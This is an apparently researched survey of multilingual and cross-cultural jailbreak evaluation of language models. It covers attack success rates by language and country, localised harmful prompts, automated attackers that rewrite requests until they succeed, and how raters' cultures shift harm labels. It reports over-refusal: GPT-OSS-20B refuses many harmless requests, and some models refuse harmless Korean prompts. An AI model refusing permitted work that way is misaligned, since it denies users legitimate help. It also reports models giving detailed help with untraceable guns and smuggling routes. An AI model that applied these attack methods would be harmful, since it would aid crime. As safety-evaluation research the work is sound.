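The sample is too small to rank the languages, because the totals range only from five unsafe answers in Tagalog to eight in Swahili and Bengali. The results also don't show what caused the effect, which would disappear if the judge had wrongly flagged about 9% of the non-English answers. Gaikwad acknowledges that nobody checked the judge's labels. Most of the unsafe answers (24 of 35) came from the third of the prompts that include a passage of background text, which gives a translator more chances to make errors. To check the translations, Gaikwad kept only the prompts on which two translation systems roughly agreed, and the rate in each language changed by at most 2.4 points.

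The English result also depends on which harms Gaikwad counted. The test originally had another 25 prompts, which asked for copyrighted material. Llama reproduced English song lyrics on request but could not write fluent Yoruba ones. Gaikwad dropped this category, reasoning that it measured ability instead of safety. The choice is reasonable, but it removed a kind of harm for which English was the riskier language.

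Wang and colleagues had tested the same model in Yoruba and found that it complied with 82.9% of harmful prompts, whereas Gaikwad's rate is 9.3%. The prompts differed, but the success criterion probably matters more. Gaikwad counted an attack as successful only if a judge found the answer unsafe, which would usually exclude incoherent answers, while a count of compliance can include them. English was safer in both tests, but someone planning to release this model in Nigeria would draw very different conclusions from them.

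Gaikwad attributes the fall from 79% in 2023 to improved multilingual safety training. The two figures are too different to establish this, since they come from different models, prompts and languages, and the 79% counts an attack as successful if it works in any of four languages. Gaikwad's argument for why some gap should persist is more convincing. Developers correct the failures they hear about, and AI incident databases rely mostly on English-language news. A failure in Yoruba is less likely to be recorded, so faster patching would mainly help people whose problems already get reported.

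### Joint tests by government institutes

In 2025, government AI institutes in what was then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes jointly tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English and nine other languages (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). The institutes translated or checked the prompts and had people who knew each language assess the answers. An answer had to be both safe and relevant to be acceptable, so some of the failures were nonsensical rather than harmful.

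On average, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%. Every language came within about 10 to 15 percentage points of English. Vij and colleagues describe the other languages as lagging "slightly", but a gap of that size can be important. If 90% of a model's English answers are acceptable, a 10-point drop doubles the share of bad answers, from 10% to 20%.

The gap also depended on the type of harm. It was widest for prompts that tried to override the model's instructions, where at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. Japanese and Korean have plenty of digital text, so scarce text alone would not predict this result. For privacy, English did worse than the other languages, trailing the best of them by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other.

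The exercise also raises doubts about studies that use only automated judges, as Gaikwad's did. The labels from the institutes' judge model differed from the human annotators' labels on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. These differences are as large as the gap between languages that such studies try to measure. The judge model's most common mistake was to label an answer safe when it opened with a warning and then gave the harmful content. An automated judge that makes this mistake more often in Japanese than in English would make answers in Japanese look safer than they are.

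Vij and colleagues present their results as indicative because most languages had a single test run and few annotators. The network's next exercise tested agents, covering leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The network reported it in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2025) under its new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

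### Small gaps, reversed gaps and what averages hide

Critics of this view reply that for many recent models the gap has become small or has reversed. Zhang and colleagues found that 22 of their 61 configurations did worst in English, and Marx and Dunaiski found that translation alone rarely works on commercial chatbots any more. In *TukaBench* (2026), a jailbreak test set for African languages, switching from English to an African language raised the attack success rate for some models and left it unchanged or lowered it for others. Non-engagement, meaning answers that were neither harmful nor a refusal, rose sharply and more consistently.

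This is a strong objection to any general rule that a model is less safe outside English. Defenders of the rule can answer that averages hide how particular models perform in particular languages. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, gives attack success rates for eight open models in dozens of languages. The table shows four of the models.

| Language | Qwen-27B | Olmo-32B | Llama-70B | Apertus-1.5-8B |
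|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.0% | 1.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Bengali | 0.0% | 15.5% | 9.8% | 1.6% |
| Belarusian | 0.0% | 26.8% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Amharic | 0.0% | 2.8% | 9.4% | 17.2% |

Apertus, an open model from Switzerland, looks nearly perfect except in Amharic. Olmo does well in Amharic but badly in Belarusian. Qwen has no visible weakness, so the gap between languages isn't inevitable. A near-zero attack success rate can also be misleading, because GPT-OSS-20B, another of the eight models, achieves one partly by refusing many harmless requests in every language.

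However, anyone who searches many languages for the worst one will find a bad-looking result by chance. Sabadin and colleagues point out that the measured gap between a moderation system's best- and worst-served languages is too large even when the system serves all of them equally well. If a model's true rate is 10% in each of 20 languages and a tester sends 50 prompts in each, the highest and lowest measured rates will typically be about 16 points apart. Olmo's 26-point difference between Chinese and Belarusian is too large to explain this way, since the percentages imply more than a hundred prompts in each language, but chance could explain many smaller differences in multilingual tests.

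Sabadin and colleagues also tested five open moderation systems in 11 languages to see whether better systems close the gap. The more capable systems were better at telling harmful messages from harmless ones in nine of the languages, but stayed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters. The gap between the best- and worst-served languages was therefore wider for the more capable systems.

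## The case that rates from different cultures measure different things

People who hold the first two positions assume that a 5% attack success rate in English and a 20% rate in Korean measure the same thing. Those who hold the third doubt this, and think the gap may come from the tests rather than the model.

### What an attack success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft give the general argument behind this doubt. They draw on measurement theory, which social scientists use to put numbers on things like democracy or intelligence. They begin with a medical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive, compared with 40% on the standard one. Doctors want to know about future patients, so they treat each figure as an estimate of the survival rate in a larger population. If the trial measured survival after two years for the new treatment and after three for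 the standard one, the comparison would be unfair however many patients took part.

An attack success rate is an estimate too. A tester sends a few hundred prompts to learn about the much larger number that people might send. Three choices determine what the rate estimates:

- the success criterion, *s*, meaning the true standard of harm, which a judge can only approximate
- the goal distribution, *D*, meaning which harmful requests people make and how often they make each one
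- the conditions, *C*, such as how many tries the attacker gets and what the attacker knows about the model

For an attacker who sends each base request once, without disguise, the quantity is

α = Pr[ *s*(*L*(*x*), *x*) = 1 ], with *x* drawn from *D*

Here *x* is a base request, *L*(*x*) is the model's answer, and *s* equals 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. α is the probability that a request picked at random from *D* gets a harmful answer. The formula changes under other conditions. For example, in a best-of-ten rate, α is the probability that at least one of ten answers is harmful.

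Nobody can observe α directly, so the tester uses a finite list of prompts in place of *D* and a judge in place of *s*. In the library example, *s* is what the librarians themselves would consider a spoiler.

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two rates are comparable if they meet two requirements. The first, conceptual coherence, is that comparing the two underlying quantities makes sense. Comparing two-year survival with three-year survival fails this requirement, as does comparing a one-try rate with a best-of-ten rate. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate is a good estimate of its own α, which requires the prompts to resemble the requests in *D* and the judge's verdicts to match *s*.

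Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate a failure of validity with 160 prompts that another research group had written to break AI companies' usage policies. That group reported success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for prompts about political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten political prompts against OpenAI's policy and concluded that answering would clearly break the policy for one prompt, be borderline for seven and be clearly allowed for two. A model could therefore have a high attack success rate in this category by answering questions that the policy allowed it to answer.

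### What changes with the country

Most of their examples compare models or attack methods, but a few involve different countries or languages. They point out that a tester who applies an American definition of toxic speech to a system in the UK may get a precise number that doesn't measure toxic speech as British users understand it. To compare toxic speech in English and French in Canada, testers need one definition broad enough for both languages, but they should use different prompts and scoring methods for each. By this reasoning, a Korean test could be comparable to an English one even if they share no prompts, while a word-for-word translation might not be.

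The goal distribution is the easiest of the three choices to overlook. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10% of fraud prompts and 40% of hate speech prompts. If one country's test set is 80% fraud prompts and 20% hate speech prompts, the overall rate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% = 16%. If the other country's test set has the opposite mix, the same model's rate is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 40% = 34%, more than twice as high.

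The mix can also reverse a ranking. The table adds a second invented model, which is worse on fraud and better on hate speech.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud prompts | 10% | 20% |
| Hate speech prompts | 40% | 25% |
| Overall, with 80% fraud and 20% hate speech | 16% | 21% |
| Overall, with 20% fraud and 80% hate speech | 34% | 24% |

A buyer in the first country would choose X and a buyer in the second would choose Y, and both could be right.

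Testers can partly solve this by reporting each category separately, or by reweighting both test sets to a common mix, as epidemiologists adjust for age when they compare death rates. But that works only if the prompts within a category are equally hard to refuse in both countries. Chouldechova and colleagues make a similar point about comparing different categories, which they liken to giving a novice test in one subject and a graduate-level test in another.

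Their solution is to draw the prompts from what users actually ask. A higher rate in Korea would then mean that harmful requests succeed more often there in practice, whether because the model is weaker in Korean or because Korean users ask for different things. Testing the same requests in both languages is also coherent, but the two comparisons aren't interchangeable. A regulator in Seoul can use the rate for actual requests, while an engineer who wants to know whether the Korean language weakens refusals needs the same requests in both languages.

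The success criterion is harder to define. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reports interviews with 22 researchers who red-team models. Two mentioned how hard it is to decide whether a model that supplies Ed Sheeran's lyrics has infringed copyright, and so whether the attack succeeded. The answer can also depend on the country's law. None of the 22 had worked on red teaming with an expert from outside computer science.

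### Harms that belong to one place

A harm missing from a test set doesn't count toward the overall rate, however common it is locally. *Going PLACES* (2026), a project in which people in the Global South tried to get harmful pictures out of image generators, shows how this can happen. The submission form listed familiar harms, such as violence and sexual content, but participants could also choose "Other" and describe what was wrong. From those descriptions, which a form without "Other" would not have collected, the researchers identified problems they call ontological erasure (roughly, leaving out local ways of life) and normative dissonance (roughly, clashing with local norms).

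Disinformation tests have a similar problem. *Anecdoctoring* (2025) generates test prompts about false claims from real fact checks, because the claims in circulation differ by culture as well as by language. Translating an American conspiracy theory into Hindi may produce a prompt that nobody in India would send.

Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, tried to measure how much harm is local. They paid native speakers of eight languages to write about 900 harmful prompts per language and label each one "global" or "local". A global harm is one that people across the world recognise as harmful, such as a question about how to kill oneself. A local harm takes cultural or historical knowledge to understand fully. Their example is a Filipino question whose premise is that the Badjao, an indigenous group shut out of the education system, should not go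 to school.

In the Aya red-teaming data, 34% of the 7,419 prompts are labelled as involving local harms. The share ranges from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino. English has the third-highest share, at 42%, so English-speaking countries have local harms too. The people who wrote the prompts also labelled them, so some of the variation may come from how each group understood the labels.

Aakanksha and colleagues then trained a small multilingual model on safety examples of one kind or both, and tested it in six of the languages with GPT-4 as the judge. The table shows the share of prompts that got a harmful answer. The figures for the original model are calculated from the reductions they report.

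| Safety examples in training | Global prompts | Local prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | about 36% | about 26% |
| Global only | 12.2% | 10.7% |
| Local only | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| Both | 12.9% | 10.6% |

Training on global harms alone cut harmful answers to local prompts by 59%, while training on local harms alone cut harmful answers to global prompts by 78%, more than training on global harms did. Oddly, training on local harms alone also worked better than training on both, and the study doesn't establish why. The true rates are probably higher than those in the table, because native speakers who checked a sample judged roughly twice as many answers harmful as GPT-4 did.

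This is good evidence for a general disposition to refuse, and so for the carry-over view, but it doesn't make the rates comparable. The original model's 36% and 26% come from different requests, so we can't conclude from them that it handled local harms better than global ones. The prompts labelled "local" also differ in how much local knowledge they require. A model can recognise hostility in the question about the Badjao without knowing who the Badjao are, but it may not recognise a jeonse fraud as easily.

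### How often raters from different countries agree

An attack success rate can change even when the prompts stay the same, because people from different countries can disagree about whether a text is harmful.

Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, asked people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States to label 1,580 English posts as hateful or not. Each country's label for a post was the majority vote of five raters. All five countries gave the same label to only 56.2% of the posts. Pairs of countries agreed on 78.8% of posts on average, ranging from 74.0% for Singapore and South Africa to 83.7% for Australia and Britain.

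*Multi3Hate* (Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher, 2024) did the same with 300 memes, translated for raters in the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China. Raters from all five countries agreed on 44% of the memes, and raters from any two countries agreed on 74% on average. American and Indian raters agreed least, at 67%. Chinese raters called 63% of the memes hateful and American raters 51%. If the memes had been a model's answers, its attack success rate would have been 12 points higher with the Chinese raters.

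Much of this disagreement has little to do with nationality, because people in the same country disagree too. When Bui and colleagues formed groups of five raters at random from all the countries, two such groups disagreed 21% of the time. Disagreement between countries averaged 26%, so nationality added about 5 percentage points. For the United States and India, it added about 12. These figures probably understate the effect of culture somewhat, since the random groups mixed nationalities.

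Bui and colleagues also asked seven people with ties to both India and the United States to explain why the two countries' labels differed. About 85% of the explanations concerned cultural matters, such as social norms, history and stereotypes that exist in only one of the countries, while only 5% concerned language errors. Lee, Jung and colleagues attributed disagreements among their raters, who all read English, mostly to sarcasm and to the raters' own views on divisive subjects.

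Agreement also depended on the subject. Pairs of countries agreed on 78% of the memes about religion but only 61% of those about transgender people. The United States and China agreed on just 42% of the memes about transgender people, though this figure is based on few memes because the topic was one of 15.

Such disagreement makes it hard to sort harms into universal and local ones. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) distinguishes general harm from cultural harm, which distorts or demeans a particular group's values and practices. It gives a question presuming that Bengalis exploit the poor as an example of cultural harm, and one presuming that gay couples exploit the adoption system as an example of general harm. People in many countries would dispute that the adoption question is harmful. For instance, one of the posts that Lee, Jung and colleagues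 used praised Uganda for fighting homosexuality. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) sorted the raters by their countries' values and found that 11 of 15 raters in one group had called the post hateful, compared with 1 of 5 in another.

Saakyan and colleagues reanalysed eight sets of ratings to separate culture from age, gender and ethnicity. One of the largest sets came from *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024), in which 4,309 people in 21 countries rated the offensiveness of 4,554 English comments. In six of the eight sets, a rater's cultural zone helped to predict the rating even after the researchers controlled for the available demographic information. Across all eight sets, cultural zone accounted for a modest share of the remaining variation between raters, about 5% on average.

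They then looked for items that a majority in exactly one of four groups of countries would probably call unsafe. About 10% of the items in most of the sets qualified, but only about 3% did under a stricter threshold. Of the 485 such comments in D3CODE, 289 were unsafe only to raters from countries that score high on tradition and on concern with physical and economic security. A company that hired raters only in other countries would probably have labelled those comments safe.

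A change in the criterion that reclassified 10% of a model's answers could move its attack success rate by up to 10 points. That would matter little for a model with a rate of 60%, but it is more than the rate Zhang and colleagues measured for any Claude or GPT configuration on MultiJail. These studies deliberately used contentious material, so the real effect on most jailbreak tests is probably smaller. Half of the D3CODE comments, for example, came from a sample that favoured those on which earlier raters had disagreed. People are likely to agree more about bomb-making instructions than about a meme.

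Judgments of severity also vary across cultures. *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* (Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 1,696 internet users in eight countries. In every country, perceived severity rose exponentially from the mildest content to the worst, but people disagreed about which content was worst. When a test weights answers by severity, as ROK-FORTRESS does, people in different countries may therefore disagree about both whether an answer is harmful and how much it should count.

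Replacing human raters with a model still involves a choice of culture. Bui and colleagues tested five models that can read images on memes in different languages. In 42 of 50 combinations of model, language and input, the model's labels matched those of American raters more closely than those of raters from any other country, whatever language the memes were in.

### Whether models know which norms are universal

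If standards differ between countries, a model used worldwide has to distinguish the standards that differ from those that don't. *SCOPEBENCH* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 3,323 norms. Of these, 2,348 are specific to cultures in 49 countries, such as the Chinese rule against standing chopsticks upright in a bowl of rice. The other 975 are meant to apply to everyone, such as the ban on torture.

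Liang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write a false statement for each way of getting a norm's scope wrong, then asked 21 models whether each statement was accurate. They counted an answer as harmful if the model accepted the false statement or replaced it with another error. Nobody was trying to get forbidden content out of the models, so the resulting figure is not an attack success rate. The table gives the range for 20 of the models.

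| Error | What the false statement claims | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Scope inflation | One culture's norm binds everyone | 4.2–17.1% |
| Scope deflation | A universal norm belongs to one culture | 47.6–86.5% |
| Scope displacement | One country's norm belongs to another country | 44.1–70.9% |

Overall harmful-response rates ranged from 29.0% for OpenAI's o3-mini to 51.2% for DeepSeek-V3. This range excludes Claude Haiku 4.5, which declined to assess about a fifth of the statements, usually on the grounds that its job was software development. The overall rates depend on the mix of statement types, because the test has 975 deflation statements but 2,348 of each other type. With equal numbers of all three types, o3-mini's rate would be 33% and DeepSeek-V3's 58%.

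The models often classified a norm correctly but still accepted a false statement about it. Six of them labelled norms as universal or specific with at least 97% accuracy, yet gave harmful answers to between 40% and 42% of the false statements. Liang and colleagues conclude that a model can identify a norm's scope but fail to apply that information. Some models may instead have interpreted the statements loosely. A model might accept a claim that presents the ban on torture as one country's custom because that country does ban torture.

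The list of universal norms is also open to question, because about two-thirds of it (647 of 975) comes from existing safety and ethics benchmarks, including HarmBench, and whether such lists apply everywhere is part of the dispute. Three annotators checked each candidate norm, and the researchers dropped the 23.5% whose proposed label fewer than two annotators confirmed. Many of the dropped norms combined a widely shared value with a local form, as hospitality customs do, so the test leaves out many of the norms that would be hardest for a model to classify as universal or not. All the prompts are in English, so the results can't show whether a model does better in the culture's own language.

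### Harms that nearly everyone condemns

People who trust English rates can object that this evidence concerns hate speech, offence and etiquette, while the harms that worry developers most are condemned nearly everywhere. Developers don't need raters in five countries to establish that a model shouldn't help someone make a nerve agent or sexually abuse a child. Liang and colleagues were able to draw on treaties against torture and for the rights of children, although they acknowledge that some philosophical and legal traditions contest universal norms. Native speakers labelled 66% of the prompts in the Aya data as global, even though its collectors set out to capture local harms.

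The objection refutes the general claim that rates from different cultures can't be compared. For chemical weapons, the success criterion and the chemistry an attacker would ask about are much the same in Seoul and Washington. If a model answers 2% of such requests in English and 20% in Korean under the same conditions, and the translations and judges are sound, a developer can learn something real about the model from the difference.

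But two cultures that agree a harm is wrong can share a success criterion and still have different goal distributions. Koreans and Americans both condemn fraud, but a Korean landlord can commit different frauds from an American one. A low English rate on fraud and a high Korean rate could therefore both be accurate without showing that the model is weaker in Korean. For hate speech, the success criterion may differ too. This makes an overall rate that averages weapons, fraud and hate speech hard to compare between countries, even if the weapons prompts would be comparable on their own.

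## Whether language or local content changes the rate

If a model gives harmful answers more often in a Korean test than in an American one, the cause could be the Korean language, the Korean content or both. Developers need to know which, because more safety training in Korean might fix weak refusals in Korean but may not help a model that fails to recognise jeonse fraud in any language.

### Why translation cannot answer the question

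An American test translated into Korean measures how a model responds to Korean prompts about American banks and agencies, which few Koreans ask about. A test written in Korea changes both the language and the local content, so either could cause a different attack success rate. To separate the two effects, a tester needs four versions of each prompt, with the American and Korean content each written in both English and Korean.

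Suppose the library tries this with its chatbot, asking about English and Korean detective novels in both languages. The table gives invented attack success rates.

| | English novels | Korean novels |
|---|---|---|
| Questions in English | 30% | 25% |
| Questions in Korean | 20% | 22% |

The chatbot is 10 points safer in Korean on the original questions (20% against 30%) but only 3 points safer on questions about Korean novels. A tester who only translated the original questions would miss this difference. If the effects of language and content simply added up, Korean questions about Korean novels would succeed 15% of the time (30 − 10 − 5), but the actual rate is 22%. Statisticians call this an interaction. When there is one, results from even a perfect translation can mislead a tester about local content.

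### American and Korean versions of the same attacks

Lee and colleagues, from the American data company Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute, made all four versions of 670 adversarial prompts that mention particular places, institutions or people. Another 565 prompts have no local references and exist in two versions, English and Korean. The prompts ask for help with weapons, political violence and crime, or for sensitive information about military bases and infrastructure.

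Their measure is a severity-weighted risk score rather than an attack success rate, and a refusal scores 0. The average over all prompts, *R*, runs from 0 to 100. They then define two effects, here with the setting written after the language:

language effect = *R*(English) − *R*(Korean)

context effect = ½ { [*R*(English, US) − *R*(English, Korea)] + [*R*(Korean, US) − *R*(Korean, Korea)] }

A positive effect means that the Korean version is safer. In the library example, Korean novels lowered the rate by 5 points for English questions but raised it by 2 points for Korean ones, so the average context effect is ½ × (5 − 2) = 1.5 points.

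Moving English prompts from an American to a Korean setting lowered the risk score of all 14 models. The researchers had expected Korean settings to make models less safe, because safeguards built around Western cases might not recognise them. On the prompts without local references, 12 of the models had lower risk scores in Korean than in English, and the exceptions were Qwen3 and Gemini 3 Pro. The language effect averaged 10.2 points and the context effect 4.5 points, but the comparison is rough because the first comes from the 565 prompts without local references and the second from the other 670.

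Mistral Large 3, a French model, had the largest drop in Korean, at 28 points. Poor Korean skills can't fully explain such drops, because three models built in Korea (HyperCLOVA X, Kanana 2 and K-EXAONE) also scored significantly lower in Korean. Extra caution explains part of the effect, since refusals were about 7 points more common in Korean and some models refused up to twice as many harmless prompts. But 12 of the 14 models also gave less harmful content in Korean when they did answer.

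The context effect was smallest for leaks of military and infrastructure information, at 3.3 points, compared with 5.1 for chemical, biological, nuclear and explosive threats. If the effect arose because models know less about Korean targets, it should have been largest for leaks. This is weak evidence against that explanation, because the margins of error overlap and the scoring for leaks gives a model no credit for making up the details.

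Many individual results also go against the averages. Lee and colleagues counted the cases in which a model was safe with one version of a prompt and unsafe with another. When only the language differed, the Korean version was the safe one in 711 cases and the English version in 336. When only the setting differed, the Korean setting was the safe one in 1,072 cases and the American setting in 751. Claude Opus 4.5 gave detailed help with acquiring an untraceable gun in Dallas but refused the same request about Incheon, citing local law. Llama 4 Maverick showed the reverse pattern when it refused to plan a smuggling route from Mexico to the United States but planned one from China to Korea. A developer who saw only the average effect of setting would conclude that American prompts are the harder test and would miss failures like Llama's.

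The study also compared the effect of language in an American setting with its effect in a Korean one. The effect was 7.7 points smaller in the Korean setting for K-EXAONE and 7.0 points smaller for Kanana 2. No other model's difference remained significant after correcting for testing 14 models. So a translated test clearly overstates the effect of Korean on local prompts for these two models, but may estimate it fairly well for many of the others. It would still not measure the effect of the setting itself.

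### The same requests without attack methods

Expert red-teamers had refined the attacks by trying them repeatedly on American models such as GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. Lee and colleagues suspected that this had fitted the attacks to English, and that translation therefore weakened them even when it preserved their meaning. In the library, a proofreader's story polished over fifty attempts in English might sound odd in Korean and fail for that reason alone.

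To check, they reduced all 1,235 prompts to plain requests of one or two sentences and measured how often each model complied. Overall compliance was only 9.6%, and the average language effect almost disappeared, falling to 0.9 points. That average combines opposite results for closed and open models. The closed models, which people can use only through their developers' services, were safer in Korean both with the attack methods (by 4.0 points) and without them (by 4.5). The open models, whose weights anyone can download, were 13.7 points safer in Korean with the attack methods but 6.0 points less safe without them. This change of direction is clear, but the sizes are not directly comparable because one test used risk scores and the other used compliance rates.

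This suggests that the open models had looked safer in Korean mainly because translation had damaged the attacks. Their refusals were weaker in Korean, which fits the view that English results understate the risk. For the closed models, Korean itself seems to prompt some caution.

The four Korean models complicate the division between open and closed models. Their weights are open too, but HyperCLOVA X and Kanana 2 complied less often in Korean than in English, by 15.0 and 7.1 points, and K-EXAONE and Solar Open showed almost no difference. More safety training in Korean is one possible reason, though the study doesn't test it.

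The other open models' weakness doesn't appear in every translated test either. Lee and colleagues also ran MultiJail on 13 recent models, and unsafe answers were about as common in its three low-resource languages (24.5%) as in its four high-resource ones (22.2%). Of the five open models that had complied more often with plain requests in Korean, only Mistral Large 3 did worse in the low-resource languages, by 8.8 points.

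### Local names in 58 languages

*How I Aligned Your Model* covers far more languages by using models instead of expert translators. The researchers turned 200 harmful requests from HarmBench into templates by replacing the harmful words with blanks. They filled the blanks in English, in translation with generic terms, and in translation with local groups, institutions or events. The table compares attack success rates for the eight models.

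| Model | English templates | Translated | Localised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-32B | 0.2% | 13.7% | 11.9% |
| Apertus-70B | 5.3% | 13.0% | 6.0% |
| Apertus-8B | 6.8% | 10.1% | 12.2% |
| Llama-70B | 8.0% | 5.3% | 2.6% |
| Gemma-31B | 6.0% | 4.2% | 2.5% |
| Apertus-1.5-8B | 0.3% | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Qwen-27B | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Olmo gave no harmful answers to the 200 original requests in English, so a developer who tested only those would have found nothing to fix. On the translated templates, its average rate of harmful answers was 13.7%, ranging from 2.4% in French to 25.8% in Albanian. The rate also reached 24.4% in Greek, which has much more digital text than most of the languages that people worry about. Llama was least safe in English. Its rate on the original requests was 13.0%, and turning them into English templates lowered it by 5 points, so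 the English templates are a fairer baseline for the translations than the original requests are.

Localised prompts had a lower average rate than translated ones for seven of the eight models, which seems to agree with the context effect in the Korean study. But the two averages do not cover the same requests. Only 27% of the templates had a gap where local content made sense, and the models received 173,743 translated prompts but only 9,934 localised ones. A request for malicious code probably has fewer places for a local name than a request for extremist propaganda. If models refuse the propaganda more reliably, the localised average will be lower even if local names make no difference.

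The researchers also tested the difference between the averages across languages and found it significant for most models. But their test appears to pair the averages by language rather than by request, since its translated rates match those for the whole set. It therefore doesn't remove the problem.

A smaller experiment on Apertus-8B and Olmo compared the different fillings on the same requests in the same twelve languages. The researchers also made a localised version that kept the template's wording fixed, because their model had otherwise been allowed to rephrase the sentence around a local name.

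| Version of the prompt | Apertus-8B | Olmo-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Generic terms | 11.2% | 14.0% |
| Local names, same wording | 13.1% | 13.3% |
| Local names, rephrased | 13.9% | 14.4% |

The three rates for each model are within 3 points of each other. Olmo's apparent advantage on localised prompts disappears, so its lower average in the larger comparison may come from the choice of requests. Nobody has run this check on the other six models, and Apertus-70B and Llama had much larger gaps between their translated and localised averages.

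The researchers nevertheless report that local names expose failures that translation misses. Both findings can be true because different sets of requests can produce the same rate. Suppose 14 of the library's hundred questions succeed with generic wording and 14 succeed with local names, with 8 in common. The attack success rate is 14% either way, but a tester who tried only generic wording would miss six failures. The overlap is 40%, since 8 of the 20 questions that succeed with either wording succeed with both. The study measured overlaps of 45% for Apertus-8B and 40% for Olmo. About 45% of the failures that occurred with only one of the two wordings occurred with local names.

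Those failures may not depend on local content, because a second set of generic terms would also break some requests that the first set didn't. Many templates succeed with some fillings and fail with others, and in most of the models, such templates produced at least 83% of all unsafe answers on HarmBench. A useful test would compare the overlap in failures between two generic sets with the overlap between a generic set and a local one. If the overlaps were the same, a tester could find the extra failures by trying more prompts, without knowing the culture.

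Averages over 58 languages can also hide places where localisation matters. In Hausa, a West African language, Apertus-1.5-8B gave harmful answers to 11.1% of translated prompts and 38.6% of localised ones, although its two averages over all languages are almost the same. Llama's rate in Hausa rose from 11.0% to 19.9%, and Apertus-70B's from 9.6% to 19.3%. The requests in these comparisons are also unmatched, and Hausa stands out partly because it is an extreme case among many languages. Repeating the matched experiment in Hausa would still be sensible.

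### Separate attacks for ten countries

Choi and colleagues started from harms found in each country rather than adapting American prompts. They used 450 attacks for each of ten countries, in the country's main language (Hindi for India). Half the requests for each country involve types of harm shared across countries, such as telephone scams, and half involve types specific to that country, such as jeonse fraud in Korea.

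Averaged over ten widely used models, the attack success rate was lowest in the United States, at 34.5%. Indonesia (38.7%) and Turkey (39.1%) came next, followed by India, France and Germany (42% to 44%) and Japan and Spain (about 48%). The rate was 52.8% in Korea and 57.0% in the United Arab Emirates. The table compares the models in three of the countries.

| Model | United States | Korea | United Arab Emirates |
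|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.4% | 4.9% | 9.1% |
| Grok-4.20 | 3.1% | 38.9% | 26.2% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 4.0% | 7.1% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 7.1% | 29.1% | 40.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 29.1% | 74.2% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.4% | 61.8% | 78.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 37.3% | 69.3% | 84.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.4% | 45.3% | 63.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 99.3% | 99.1% | 97.8% |

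The American rates are a poor guide to the Korean ones. Grok's rate is more than twelve times as high in Korea, while GPT-5.4's rises by only 5 points.

Rankings carry over better than the rates do. The American and Korean rankings have a correlation of 0.85, where 1 would mean the same order. Much of that comes from the extremes, since the Claude models do well in both countries and Llama and Mistral do very badly. For the six models in between, the correlation is only 0.43. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, does 11 points better than GPT-5.4 in the United States but 29 points worse in Korea.

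Country-specific harms had an average attack success rate of 45.3%, only 1.1 points above the 44.2% for shared harms. Grok had the largest gap, at 4.3 points, while Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted attacks slightly better on the country-specific harms. The comparison is too weak to show that models handle unfamiliar local harms about as well as familiar ones. Choi and colleagues note that they had localised the shared harms too, so a telephone scam prompt might mention a Korean bank and messaging app. The way they selected attacks may also have narrowed the gap, because an automated attacker kept rewriting each request until it worked on other models. If country-specific requests were initially easier to get past a model, this rewriting may have evened out the difference.

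The differences between countries have several possible causes. Each country appears with only one language, so the test can't separate the effect of the language from the effect of the country. Each country also has its own prompts, and the Korean ones may be harder to refuse. General skill in the language explains little of the difference. The models scored almost the same in Korean (84.4%) and Turkish (84.5%) on Global-MMLU, a test of general knowledge in many languages, but the attack success rate was 52.8% in Korea and 39.1% in Turkey.

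Choi and colleagues kept only attacks that had succeeded against one of three probe models, GPT-4.1, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These attacks may work better on other OpenAI and Google models than on Claude or Grok. Average attack success rates were 43% to 59% for OpenAI's and Google's models, compared with 3% and 6% for the two Claude models and 31% for Grok. The choice of probe models can't fully explain these differences, because Llama and Mistral had the highest rates even though none of the probes came from their model families.

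This selection could also affect the comparison of countries. If the probe models refused less reliably in Korean, crude Korean attacks would have been good enough to keep, while American ones would have needed more work. The test would then understate how much easier it is to attack a model in Korean. If the probe models were unusually cautious in Korean, the bias would go the other way.

Testing a single type of harm would at least avoid comparing different mixes of fraud, hate speech and self-harm. Choi and colleagues point to JailNewsBench, which tests whether jailbroken models write fake news about 34 regions. Even then, false stories about some regions may be harder to recognise than those about others.

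### Why the Korean results disagree

Studies of Korea seem to contradict each other. Lee and colleagues found lower risk in the Korean language and in Korean settings, but Choi and colleagues found higher attack success rates in Korea than in the United States for nine of ten models. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that results from two other test sets also suggest higher risk. Korean prompts adapted with CAGE, a method that uses a language model to fit harmful prompts to a culture, succeeded more often than direct translations. In KSAFE-MM, a Korean test set that combines text and images, prompts with local content succeeded more often than generic ones, especially when an image supplied the local content.

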